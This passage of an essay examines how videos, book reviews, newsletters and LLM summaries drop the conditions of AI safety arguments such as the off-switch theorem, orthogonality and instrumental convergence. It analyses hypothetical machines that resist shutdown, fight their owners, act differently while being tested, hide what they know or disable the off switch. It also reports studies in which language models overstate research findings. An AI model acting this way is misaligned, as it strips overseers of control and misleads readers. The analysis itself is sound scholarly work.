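Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false". This conclusion depends on reading "a wide range of final goals" as a random draw from every possible set of desires. Bostrom didn't define the range, so Gallow had to choose a definition, and he argues that the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to favour human-like desires. But random desires include many that no designer would want, such as a desire for an exact arrangement of furniture on a particular Tuesday. Gallow grants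 the random draw only for the sake of argument, and thinks it fair to expect that training a machine for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task.

A robot whose only goal is to play as much chess as possible has a reason to stay on, as Omohundro argued, regardless of how many other possible goals would give a machine the same reason. Gallow's results weaken the claim that this reason applies to nearly every machine, but they don't affect the argument about the chess robot.

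### Replies and a further objection

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept part of Gallow's criticism without giving up the argument. They cite him and write that the exact force of instrumental convergence arguments "remains under investigation". They agree that a machine might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without trying to wipe out its rivals.

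Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further than Gallow by attacking goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible. Rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. They argue that an agent doesn't violate this requirement by giving up a goal, because it then no longer has that goal. A chess robot that lets its owner turn it into a draughts robot would be making no mistake, since the draughts robot has no goal of playing chess.

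In a comment on the paper, a reader objected that a machine may judge all future states by the values it has now. A chess robot of that kind would foresee that switching to draughts means playing less chess, so it would resist the switch. The reader thinks people will probably build such machines, partly because humans are roughly like this and partly because nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that aren't.

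## What did video explainers keep and leave out?

Two years before *Human Compatible* came out, Robert Miles (2017) explained in *AI "stop button" problem* why an advanced machine might fight anyone who tried to switch it off. The video appeared on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science for a general audience. Miles was closer to the research than most presenters, since he had suggested the word "corrigibility" that Soares and colleagues used. He returned in August 2017 with a sequel on assistance games, and he also makes videos for his own channel.

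### The robot, the tea and the baby

Summify's *AI "Stop Button" Problem* is a machine-made summary of the first video. Such a summary is better evidence for the order of an argument than for its wording, and it may omit conditions that Miles stated. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A robot that maximises a fixed utility function has to fetch a cup of tea, and a baby is in its way. Its owner reaches for the stop button. If she presses it there will be no tea, so the robot fights her off and may harm the baby.
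2. She makes the button worth as much to the robot as the tea. Pressing it is quicker than making tea, so the robot switches itself off at once. If she makes the button worth less, the robot goes back to fighting her.
3. She moves the button out of the robot's reach. The robot now has a reason to manipulate her, for instance by being careful around the baby while she is testing it. Miles compares this to Volkswagen, whose cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road.
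4. She keeps the button secret. A robot that understands people will eventually guess that it exists, and will hide the fact that it knows.
5. She patches each fault as it appears, which works only if she can foresee all of them.

The video ends with the problem unsolved. Its first three steps closely follow what Soares and colleagues had found about rewards that are too small or too large.

Balancing the rewards is difficult because the value of the robot's task can change. Suppose tea is worth 100 points, the robot loses a point for every minute of delay, and making tea takes five minutes. The tea is then worth 95, so a button worth 100 makes the robot switch itself off. Lowering the button to 95 makes the two equal, but only under those conditions. If the kettle has just boiled and the tea will take three minutes, the tea is worth 97 and the robot stays on. If the milk has run out, the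 tea is worth less than 95 and the robot presses the button. Utility indifference, the scheme that Soares and colleagues analysed, avoids this by recalculating the compensation for a press. Summify's account includes only fixed rewards, which are the easiest to defeat.

The argument also leaves out what the robot loses by resisting. In *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem*, a Boing Boing forum thread about the video, one commenter defended it, writing that if the button is "even fractionally less" desirable, "then the robot crushes the baby". With the tea at 95 points and the button at 94.5, the robot gains half a point by fending off its owner, provided that this takes less than thirty seconds. If the struggle would last two minutes, the robot does better to let her press the button. The omission hardly matters in Miles's opening case, where a robot that is switched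 off earns nothing and so has 95 points to gain by resisting. But the commenter extended the conclusion to a case where it depends on how much the robot loses by resisting.

Another commenter missed that "make tea" stands in for whatever more complicated goal a real machine might have, and complained that every concern in the video was about "oversimplified ways we would never do things" and that simple exceptions would deal with them. In a longer comment in the same thread, a viewer found a real assumption. The viewer imagined a robot that wants to do as much of what its owner wants as possible, with a button that only puts it to sleep, and asked why such a robot would care if the button were pressed. The viewer presented this as a matter of long-term thinking, but had also changed the robot's goal from tea to the owner's wishes, which is the starting point of an assistance game.

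### A solution with a question mark

The sequel is titled *Stop Button Solution?*. Its 2020 entry in TheTVDB, an online database of programmes, keeps the question mark, dates the 20-minute video to 3 August 2017 and describes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as "a promising solution". Both the title and the description leave open whether the method solves the problem. Russell's slides from 2019 and 2020 drop that qualification when they call the robot "provably beneficial".

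According to Summify's *Stop Button Solution?*, Miles spends much of the video on groundwork, explaining reinforcement learning and then inverse reinforcement learning. He points out that the inverse version assumes an expert who behaves optimally, and that the machine has no guidance in situations the expert never meets. He then introduces assistance games and gives the informal version of the off-switch argument, in which the robot takes the human's reaching for the button as a sign that it is doing something she doesn't want.

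This account presents the assumption of an optimal human as a fault of the older method and assistance games as the fix. Assistance games fix part of the fault, because a person can teach the robot instead of simply performing the task, and the robot can infer from repeated demonstrations that she is trying to inform it. But the off-switch theorem still assumes that she will stop the robot exactly when its plan is bad for her. A viewer could easily conclude that the new method removes this assumption.

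The condition matters because the less reliable the person is, the less the robot can learn from a press. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is about to do something wrong. It believes its owner always presses the button when it is, and presses by accident 1 time in 100 when it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, it expects one justified press and about ten accidental ones, so after a press it thinks there is about a 1 in 11 chance that it was wrong. That is enough reason to stop if it might crush a baby. But if the worst it could do is bring the wrong tea, and this would annoy her only as much as the right tea would please her, it should carry on.

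Summify's account ends with a case of this kind, in which a machine becomes so confident in its model of human preferences that it might disregard the button. This could be for the best when a person's judgement briefly fails, but it raises unsettling questions about who is in control. The 20-minute sequel raised a problem that Russell discussed in his TED talk that year only when the host asked about it.

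The warning still covers only half of the problem. A machine may be confident because it has learned a lot, or because its prior ruled out the truth from the start. In the second case, it can grow more certain even when the person makes no mistakes. Robbie grew more certain in this way when Harriet refused his paperclips. Summify's account doesn't mention priors. The table shows how the main assumptions appear in Summify's accounts of the two videos.

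| Assumption | "Stop button" problem, March 2017 | *Stop Button Solution?*, August 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine maximises | Stated: a fixed utility function | Stated: the human's reward function, which it has to learn |
| The machine understands the button | Stated, with reasons why secrecy fails | Implied |
| The person is right to press it | Implied by the baby | Implied at first, questioned at the end |
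| Resisting, or asking, costs little | Missing | Missing |
| The machine's guesses include the truth | Not needed | Missing |

### Snow, stamps and "more or less"

Miles made a video about the orthogonality thesis on his own channel in reply to comments on an earlier Computerphile video. The earlier video had described a machine that collects stamps at the expense of everything else. Some viewers said such a machine would be too stupid to count as intelligent. Others said a superintelligent machine would reason about morality better than people do, so there was nothing to worry about.

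Miles answers both with a distinction between "is" statements, about how the world is or would be, and "ought" statements, about how it should be. The argument "It is snowing, so you ought to put on a coat" depends on an unspoken "ought", such as that you ought to stay alive. No number of facts can yield an "ought" unless the premises already include one.

He then defines intelligence as whatever makes an agent effective at pursuing its goals, which mostly means answering "is" questions well, so an action is stupid only relative to a goal. Going out in the snow without a coat is foolish for someone who hopes to sunbathe but sensible for someone who has just left a sauna. A goal that serves another goal can also be stupid, like looking for a pogo stick to reach a distant town. But a terminal goal, which an agent wants for its own sake, can't be stupid in this sense because it serves no further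 goal. The stamp collector may understand human morality perfectly and use that knowledge only to manipulate people into giving it stamps.

Miles keeps Bostrom's hedge when he states the thesis. He says "more or less" twice, once about which goals a machine could have and once about how intelligent it could be while having them. He also says that he is using "intelligence" as a technical term and that viewers are free to define it differently. He argues that a machine that outwits them and turns the world into stamps will be just as dangerous even if they don't call it intelligent. This approach suits a general audience because it separates a dispute about a word from a claim about what a machine could do.

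Miles hedges less towards the end. He concludes that someone could create a powerful intelligence to pursue "any goal you can specify", and that you can't infer anything about an agent's goals from its level of intelligence. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Even if every combination of intelligence and goals is possible, some could be far more common than others, especially if designers choose the goals. In the same way, a person of any height can take up any sport, but a professional basketball player is still probably tall.

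Miles does something similar with goal preservation. He first says that an agent would "pretty much never" want to change its terminal goals, apart from bizarre edge cases. He then says that if an agent rationally wants to change a goal, it wasn't a terminal goal. But suppose someone offers the stamp collector a billion stamps if it lets them make it care about coins too. If it expects to collect fewer stamps by refusing, it should accept, even though stamps were its terminal goal. Miles's first claim allows for this case, but his second rules it out by definition.

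Miles argues that because no "ought" follows from an "is", moral behaviour depends on having the right goals and not on moral reasoning. This assumes that recognising a moral reason cannot by itself move a rational agent to act, which some philosophers reject. His example of the snow and the coat doesn't settle that question, though he may well be right about machines.

### "Any goal" and "regardless"

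Other video makers state the thesis more bluntly. In the transcript of a video meant to make it intuitive, michael lethal ai tells viewers that "Any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence". The word "can" keeps this a claim about what is possible, but it drops both of Miles's qualifiers and now includes the exceptions that Bostrom set aside.

The educational channel Crash Course is more careful. In its description of *The Alignment Problem Explained*, it asks whether a robot dedicated to a good cause could end up destroying the world, and answers "Well, maybe". It says that powerful AI "could" cause harm "unless we do something about it", much as Omohundro says his drives appear unless someone counteracts them. But it includes a wider range of goals, saying the harm could come "regardless of what it's programmed for". That would be too broad as a statement about instrumental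 convergence, because a machine programmed to shut itself down has no reason to stay on. However, the description also mentions misuse by people, which can turn almost any system to harm, so "regardless" is easier to defend here than it would be in a video about shutdown alone.

A video's claims can also change after viewers start quoting it. The web page *Lessons from Robert Miles* credits him with saying that power-seeking is "a mathematically optimal strategy" for maximising expected utility in complex environments, a much broader claim than Turner and colleagues proved. The page cites only Miles's channel, with no video or time, so a reader can't easily check whether he said it. In a much more careful quotation from the same list, narrow goals "can" encourage a machine to acquire unlimited resources "if" the machine keeps trying to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

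### What the form does to a caveat

These videos reach far more people than a conference paper is likely to. In a copy of Computerphile's video list that stepharr (2019) posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, the four newest videos were at most about two weeks old, and each had between 28,000 and 149,000 views. By March 2024, Miles's own channel had 145,000 subscribers and its most popular video had about 600,000 views, according to the podcast episode *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)* (2024).

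The order of the material probably explains the missing conditions better than running time does. Twenty minutes is long enough for about 3,000 spoken words, and "this works only if she presses the button for good reasons" takes a few seconds to say. In Summify's account of the sequel, the solution to the stop-button problem comes seventh out of nine parts and the case where it fails comes last, so someone who stops watching once the problem seems solved will miss the warning.

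A vivid example can also lead viewers to accept an unstated assumption. In Miles's example of the baby, the owner is so obviously right to press the button that few viewers will ask what happens if she is wrong. Russell's example of a self-driving car makes the opposite point just as forcefully, because a small child is at the switch. Both examples are fair, but a viewer who sees only Miles's will probably overestimate how often people are right, and one who sees only Russell's will probably overestimate how often a robot should overrule them.

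More people see a video's title than watch the video, because YouTube shows titles to people who never click. Other sites may also rewrite the title. Six days after the first stop-button video came out, Boing Boing (2017) reposted it under a headline about "how to solve" the problem. Below the headline, Boing Boing accurately described an off switch as "way more complicated than it sounds" and said that lots could go wrong. But the video offered no solution, and its sequel was five months away. Anyone who read only the headline would have learned roughly the opposite of Miles's conclusion.

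Corrections to a video reach a smaller audience than the original, or a different one. A channel can trim a published video but can't add a sentence to it, so a correction has to go in the description, a pinned comment or another video. Miles answered the objections to the stamp collector carefully and at length, but on his own channel, where people who had watched the original on Computerphile might never see the reply. Text is easier to correct. The maker of the "any goal" video posted his transcript online and asked for feedback. He could restore "more or less" to the transcript by typing three words, but he would have to record the line again to fix the video.

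## What did book reviews and written summaries keep and leave out?

Scott Alexander reviewed *Human Compatible* on his blog Slate Star Codex in January 2020, three months after it came out. He liked how normal the book made the subject sound, and his account of the off switch is just as easy to follow. In his example, an AI starts turning his dog into paperclips, and he shouts and lunges for the switch. The AI takes this as evidence about what he wants and stays still, "happy to be turned off", because being off serves his goals better than staying on.

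Alexander writes in one sentence that the machine "knows" that carrying on must be lowering its utility, and that its owner's lunge has given it "evidence" of this. The theorem supports "knows" only if the owner never stops a good plan. Suppose the robot is trimming the dog's claws and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is hurting the dog. It expects its owner to lunge 90 percent of the time if it is hurting the dog, and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. After a lunge, the chance that it was hurting the dog is only 50 percent. It should probably still stop, but it doesn't know that it was doing harm. Alexander never mentions the condition that the owner judges correctly, and few readers will notice the omission, because the owner is so obviously right about the paperclips.

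He does warn his readers that he "skipped over" a lot of "controversial math". Critics of the off-switch result mostly accept the proof and argue about whether its assumptions would hold for a real machine, but his warning could easily lead a reader to doubt the proof and accept the assumptions.

Alexander keeps the problem of a prior that excludes the truth, using Russell's example of a woman who values paperclips differently at weekends. He also explains the opposite danger, that a robot which considers every possibility may learn only what she wants at 12:08 AM on 14 January in her bedroom. This slightly overstates the danger, because a prior can include odd possibilities and still give simple ones more weight. He repeats Russell's admission that there is no working example, and calls the accompanying reassurance "half-meaningless and half-reassuring".

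But the reviewer presents all this as an "implementation hurdle" in learning what people want. The review explains that a robot with a bad prior may misjudge the value of paperclips, but it leaves out that, in the book, the same failure leads the robot Robbie to stop letting his owner, Harriet, switch him off.

The review is also inconsistent about why a machine would resist being turned off. Alexander first says that a "truly malicious" AI would hide its malice and prevent people from disabling it, but Omohundro's chess robot resists without any malice. Alexander later gives the right reason, that a deactivated paperclip machine makes fewer paperclips.

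Alexander points out that readers could miss the caveats in another chapter, on the misuse of AI. He says Russell acknowledges most of the objections there, but "A less careful reading does not reveal this." The same criticism applies to the pages on the off switch, though Alexander doesn't make it.

### What the 2022 post restored

Alexander's 2020 review only linked to Yudkowsky's objection. In October 2022, he wrote a whole post about it on his new blog, Astral Codex Ten, and admitted that it had taken him a very long time to understand. He used no formulas. To explain what it means for a machine to be unsure of its goal, he imagined telling it that its utility function is in an envelope in a safe deposit box it can't open, and that it should try to maximise that function, whatever it is.

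Unlike the review, the post also makes the case for accepting shutdown depend on how much people can achieve without the AI. In Alexander's example, the AI has just learned that people don't want blue paperclips. It now thinks they are equally likely to want red paperclips or yellow staples, so if it picks one, it can expect half of the best possible result. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they want themselves, so it should accept shutdown if it expects them to achieve at least half of that best result.

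With a million equally likely theories, the AI's own guess is nearly worthless, and people could do better with very little effort. Alexander puts the threshold at 0.001 percent, but one in a million is 0.0001 percent, which makes his argument slightly stronger.

This condition differs from the one in the theorem, where the human stops exactly the bad plans. But it makes clear that whether the machine defers depends on how well people would do without it. Alexander then presents the objection that the machine would do better still by resisting shutdown and learning the answer, and prints replies from Russell and Yudkowsky.

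The post shows that a blogger can explain the main objection to general readers without mathematics. But it appeared on a different site, more than two and a half years after the review. People who find the old review still have to follow a link to Yudkowsky's much harder article.

### A newsletter with the slogan and the theorem

Rohin Shah summarized the book in his newsletter in October 2019, within two weeks of its publication. He wrote for people who already knew the field, and warned other readers that he was skipping arguments meant for them. Citing the off-switch paper, he used almost the exact slogan, writing that an AI with doubts about the reward "will let itself be shut off".

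Further down, he summarises the paper itself, this time beginning with "If H is perfectly rational", where H is the human. He also covers the cases where other choices are as good as waiting and where the human sometimes makes mistakes, and he objects that the game ends after one decision. His main omission is the assumption that asking carries no penalty.

Shah therefore knew the conditions when he wrote the slogan. He left them out because he was summarising a 352-page book and expected readers to go on to the papers. Readers who do will find the conditions there, but anyone who quotes the summary will repeat the slogan without them.

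The short version also seems to affect one of Shah's own arguments. He worries that nobody can build a fully correct model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences. He then suggests that we may not need one, since uncertainty makes the machine "amenable to shutdowns" and people could correct mistakes as they come up, though he isn't sure such corrections would be enough. But Carey's paper, which Shah summarises in the same newsletter, shows that an error in the model can make a machine ignore the off switch.

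He is less worried than Yudkowsky about a robot that disables its off switch to keep learning. If the robot does nothing else while it learns, he writes, the result is "hardly a catastrophic outcome". He thinks the really bad cases require a robot that becomes confident in the wrong reward. He thinks a very broad prior could prevent this in principle but may take too much computation, and he finds it unclear how such a prior would handle preferences that change over time.

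### Deference as a rule that engineers write

*Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes deference as something engineers will build in. According to the review, machines "must defer to humans regularly" and ask permission, and they will be open to being switched off because engineers will program them to allow for the possibility that they are wrong.

A summary that presents deference as a rule changes both the strength of the claim and the kind of claim it is. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it calculates that deferring is best, not because it was programmed to defer. It may stop deferring when it becomes more confident or when the human seems unreliable, which a reader who thinks of deference as a rule has no reason to expect.

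The book's description on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, makes an even stronger claim. It promises, without conditions, machines that are "provably deferential and provably beneficial". Many people who never open the book will read that sentence while deciding whether to buy it.

The book's entry in a volunteer-edited online encyclopedia is more cautious, saying that a machine's uncertainty would "ideally" prevent catastrophic misunderstandings. It also includes the condition that the machine must give some probability to every logically possible human preference, citing the page in Russell's book. But it doesn't explain what happens to the machine's deference if this condition fails, and it doesn't mention the off-switch theorem or the assumption that the human is rational. The table compares the four retellings.

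| Kind of qualification | Slate Star Codex, 2020 | Rohin Shah, on the paper | *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?* | Encyclopedia entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about the human | Missing | Stated, along with what happens if she errs | Missing | Missing |
| Assumptions about the machine | It pursues its owner's goals; its prior has to include the truth | It shares the human's reward | Its programming allows for its being wrong | It gives every possible preference some probability |
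| Quantifiers | "The AI" | Waiting is "always" best if she is rational, though other moves may tie | "Machines" | "Machines" |
| The setting | One owner | One human, one robot, one decision | Missing | Missing |
| Status | "Controversial math", no working example | A very simple model that its authors expect to generalise | "Must" and "will" | "Ideally" |

Book reviews and summaries omit the assumption about the human's reliability more often than any other, although the theorem fails without it. They mention the prior more often. Russell gives the prior far more space, and a more memorable example, than he gives the human's reliability.

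### Reviews that argue about something else

Some reviewers saw little need for the theorem because they rejected the argument that leads up to it. The economist Robin Hanson's review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, quotes Russell's claim that machines with fixed objectives "will resist attempts to switch them off" but never mentions the theorem, so his readers learn about the problem but not the proposed solution.

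Hanson thinks Russell is asking for far too much. He takes Russell to mean that the whole field would have to stop building systems with simple objectives, such as a GPS that minimises travel time. But in the passage Hanson quotes, Russell makes the narrower claim that the standard approach worked well while machines were stupid and had "a limited scope of action", which describes a GPS. Hanson's reading is still understandable, since Russell also says he wants to steer AI in a radically new direction.

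David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who reviewed the book for *Nature*, praised its emphasis on ethics but found its account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent". He saw no intelligence in a robot that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. Melanie Mitchell made a similar objection in *The New York Times*, arguing that general intelligence can't exist without common sense and social judgement. These are objections to the orthogonality thesis, and they would apply however carefully Russell had stated the conditions of his theorem. Robert Miles had already answered much the same complaint about his stamp collector by separating skill from goals.

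### How written summaries get corrected

A written review can improve after publication because its author can revise it in response to readers' comments. Alex Turner, first author of the work on counting reward functions, had spent two summers at Russell's research centre when he wrote *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* in October 2019. He raised the problem of fully updated deference, the difficulty of modelling human mistakes, and his worry that the approach requires engineers to get "component after component" right enough.

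One reader asked whether "reward uncertainty", a phrase in Turner's summary, meant rewarding uncertainty or being uncertain about the reward. Turner could hardly have guessed that the phrase was ambiguous. Another reader explained that it meant the second, but a newspaper reader with the same question would have had nobody to ask.

The alternative Turner preferred was a machine that always takes the action a person would rate highest after thinking it over at length. Another commenter objected that such a machine also needs a model of that person, so it isn't obviously more robust. Turner replied that errors in its model would do less damage.

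The comments also show why experts may hesitate to correct people in public. After someone quoted remarks about Russell's centre, a commenter said that checking every quotation takes effort and that "it's just easier to not say things at all".

Comments can also fail to address the result at all. Under the Effective Altruism Forum review, people mostly argued about whether Russell's first principle unfairly favours humans over animals. One reader of Hanson's review objected to his use of the word "enormity". Reposts also often omit the comments. The copy of Shah's newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum leaves out the original comments, though it recommends them.

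Turner later added a warning to the top of the review on his own website. It says he had treated reward functions as specifying a machine's goals, which he had come to regard as a serious misconception. In many cases, he writes, a reward signal is more like a setting for how strongly each piece of training data changes the system. A system trained with a reward doesn't necessarily adopt that reward as its goal. A copy on a forum mirror lacks the warning, so readers may miss the correction, depending on which copy a search engine shows them first.

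### Summaries made by language models

Many people now ask chatbots to summarise papers. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten language models on 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and some of the models on 100 full medical articles. They used different prompts and repeated runs, producing 4,900 summaries in total.

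Researchers then checked each text for three signs of a broad conclusion: a claim about a whole category without a qualifier such as "most" or "75%", a past result reported in the present tense, and a finding turned into a recommendation. In one example, a diabetes drug had beaten a placebo at two doses over 26 weeks in young people. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" without mentioning the doses or the 26-week period.

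The table shows how many texts contained a broad conclusion when four of the newer models summarised 100 medical abstracts.

| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Subtracting the 20 abstracts whose conclusions were already broad gives the paper's headline range of 26 to 73 percent for the three worst models. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Asking for accuracy made the results worse for every other model that got this request. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the request may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested this. They also suspect that training rewards confident answers, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer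 them.

For the full articles, the models' summaries could be compared with summaries of the same studies that experts had written for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, while the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. These experts were writing for other specialists, and press officers might have done worse.

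The paper's abstract reports those odds as "nearly five times more likely", which is a different claim. Odds are how often something happens divided by how often it doesn't, so they grow much faster than the chance itself when something is already common. For LLaMA 3.3, the paper reports odds 39 times as high as for the original abstracts, but the counts in the table rise only from 20 to about 90.

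Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, goes further and says that the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 percent of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee measured whether conclusions were broader than the original, not whether the evidence supported them. The 73 percent also comes from one model with one prompt, so the press release left out qualifications when reporting a study of that same problem.

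In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that what counts as a mistake in a summary depends on the summary's purpose. A doctor may want to know what a trial means for patients now, and a summary in the present tense gives that information. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some broad statements are useful, but argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get one with the same scope as the original.

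The study's method would also miss the most important omission in retellings of the off-switch result. "A robot defers to a rational human" is a general claim in the present tense, which is proper for a theorem. Deleting "rational" makes the sentence false, but both versions would get the same code. The study is good evidence that many models of early 2025 dropped limits from medical findings, but it doesn't show how often a model would drop a condition from a proof.

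Newer studies test related tasks but don't repeat this one. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. The study used one model and a few journals from one publisher. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did, so they may overuse sweeping claims partly because they overrate how credible such claims are.

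*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 could identify weak evidence and still overstate the conclusion. When asked whether a shoulder operation helps people with muscular dystrophy to use their arms, it answered "yes" when the correct answer was "no evidence". Its explanation included the caveats that there were no randomised trials and that all the data were observational, but someone who read only the answer would have missed them.

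## Could general audiences have been given the caveats?

A caveat is useful to a general audience only if people understand it, go on reading and trusting the source, and include it when they retell the story. Psychologists and communication researchers have tested each of these conditions, mostly with news about health, the climate and official statistics. None of the studies below used a theorem about AI alignment, so they can show whether caveats in general put people off, but not whether readers would understand what "if the human is rational" means for an off switch.

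### What readers take from a caveat

Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, shortened nine press releases and presented each as a news story in three versions. One had no caveat, one added that the scientists wanted more research before generalising, and one also gave a specific reason. In a story claiming that testosterone reduces empathy, the reason was that the test was simple and missed other parts of "mind reading".

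Of 164 online participants, 83 rated how confident the researchers seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The general caveat lowered the rating by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19. A separate group of 99 people rated how easy the stories were to understand. The average was 82 without a caveat and 81 with either kind.

Readers can find a story easy without understanding its limits. Another experiment used sentences that only looked like caveats. In one, the "one caveat" to the testosterone finding was increased activity in a brain area whose function scientists debate, but that activity doesn't limit the finding. Readers still rated the researchers as about 6 points less confident. The same information had no such effect when the story introduced it as an exciting development, so the word "caveat" was enough to make readers more cautious.

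Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if they fear that most readers won't follow it. That is reasonable advice for a health story, where general caution does some good, but it works less well for a theorem. A listener who hears that a robot is provably beneficial "under certain assumptions" may trust the researchers a little less, but still won't know that the theorem assumes a person who never vetoes a good plan.

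Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* makes the related complaint that reporters often use stock phrases such as "a single study showed" in place of the scientific caveat, which is harder to explain. Russell's "a very simple example", from his TED talk, is one such phrase.

The specific caveat doesn't need difficult words. *Against conventional wisdom*, an article on health news, offers an example at first-grade reading level: "This study used mice. Mice and people are not the same." The off-switch caveat can be just as plain:

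> The proof is about a person who never makes a mistake. Real people make mistakes. A robot that knows this may ignore them.

Readers may not use information even when it is written in plain words. *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies* describes people's strong tendency to see a causal link between any two things that occur together, and suggests that recognising this tendency may matter more than extensive training in scientific methods. Stories about off switches, such as Miles's example of the baby, may sway readers in a similar way.

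### Do caveats make a story dull?

The other 81 people in the first experiment rated how interesting the stories were. Their average ratings for the three versions differed by less than half a point, and the statistical analysis favoured no effect over some effect by more than eight to one.

Bott and colleagues tested whether people were giving every story much the same score. They asked 100 people aged 18 to 24 to rate two stories chosen to appeal to them and two chosen to be dull. The choice of story changed the ratings by 10 points on average, and the caveat changed them by 0.2.

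Editors decide what gets published, so a final experiment put 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom and asked them which press releases deserved coverage. Some releases carried an unusually blunt caveat that the study could not show cause and effect. The caveat had no detectable effect on which releases the students picked. In explaining their decisions on the releases that carried it, they gave 17 reasons related to the caveat and 306 unrelated ones, such as novelty or audience size. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and working editors may be less tolerant of caveats than students.

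An alignment caveat could still weaken a story more than "more research is needed", which leaves the exciting finding about testosterone intact. If the finding is that robots will let people switch them off, adding "as long as they trust your judgement" removes a good part of what made it exciting. But a writer can make this caveat part of the story, because a self-driving car that rightly ignores a toddler's commands is probably more memorable than one that always obeys.

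### Do caveats cost trust?

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

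| Version | Average trust in the number | Average trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to trust in the number or in the writers, but the vague statement lowered both. A second experiment found the same pattern for trust in the number but not for trust in the writers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) later tested ranges on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. A range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source.

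The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* describes the wording that did best in the earlier research. It labelled the figure an estimate and followed it with the range, as in an unemployment rate of "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7%–4.1%)". Such a caveat takes up only part of a sentence and shows readers how far off the figure might be. The comparison with a theorem is loose, because a theorem's condition isn't a range of error. But if the same pattern holds, telling readers exactly what the off-switch theorem assumes should reduce trust less than telling them that it makes assumptions.

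It also matters who gives the caveat. In the dissertation *Simplifying Science* (Jensen 2007), 910 undergraduates each read one of five versions of a news article about cancer research. They trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the article contained more uncertainty and attributed it to the scientists who had done the study, but not when outside scientists raised the doubts. Russell is therefore in a good position to explain the limits of his own theorem, whereas critics who point out the same limits may earn less trust.

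*Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, by Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues, also found that hedging didn't discourage readers. Among 1,082 participants, hedged stories left people less fatalistic about cancer.

Reviews of the wider literature find that communicating uncertainty has small effects, which depend on the kind of uncertainty. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 48 experiments. Most of the harm to credibility came from experiments that presented uncertainty as disagreement among scientists, which never had a positive effect. Error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility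 very slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, while disagreement lowered it by 0.12.

These reviews suggest that readers would react worse to a dispute between experts, such as "Yudkowsky thinks Russell's approach fails", than to a limit of the result, such as "The theorem assumes a rational human". A writer can state the theorem's conditions without mentioning the dispute, but still has to report the dispute if it bears on whether the approach is safe.

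The most recent review gives even less reason to worry that admitting uncertainty reduces trust in a source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust, and 23 of the studies individually showed none. The review also found that most of the studies used made-up situations with no real communicator, which makes the findings harder to apply to a famous professor on a stage.

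People can react in opposite ways even when the average effect is near zero. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies of environmental risk in which 25 to 49 percent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8 to 20 percent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that caveats reduce trust most among people whose beliefs the evidence supports. If so, a caveat about the off switch would annoy the readers who most wanted the reassurance. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization, and risk protection* calls admitting uncertainty "a double-edged sword", because lay people may attribute it to a lack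 of expertise and political activists may exploit it.

### Do caveats survive retelling?

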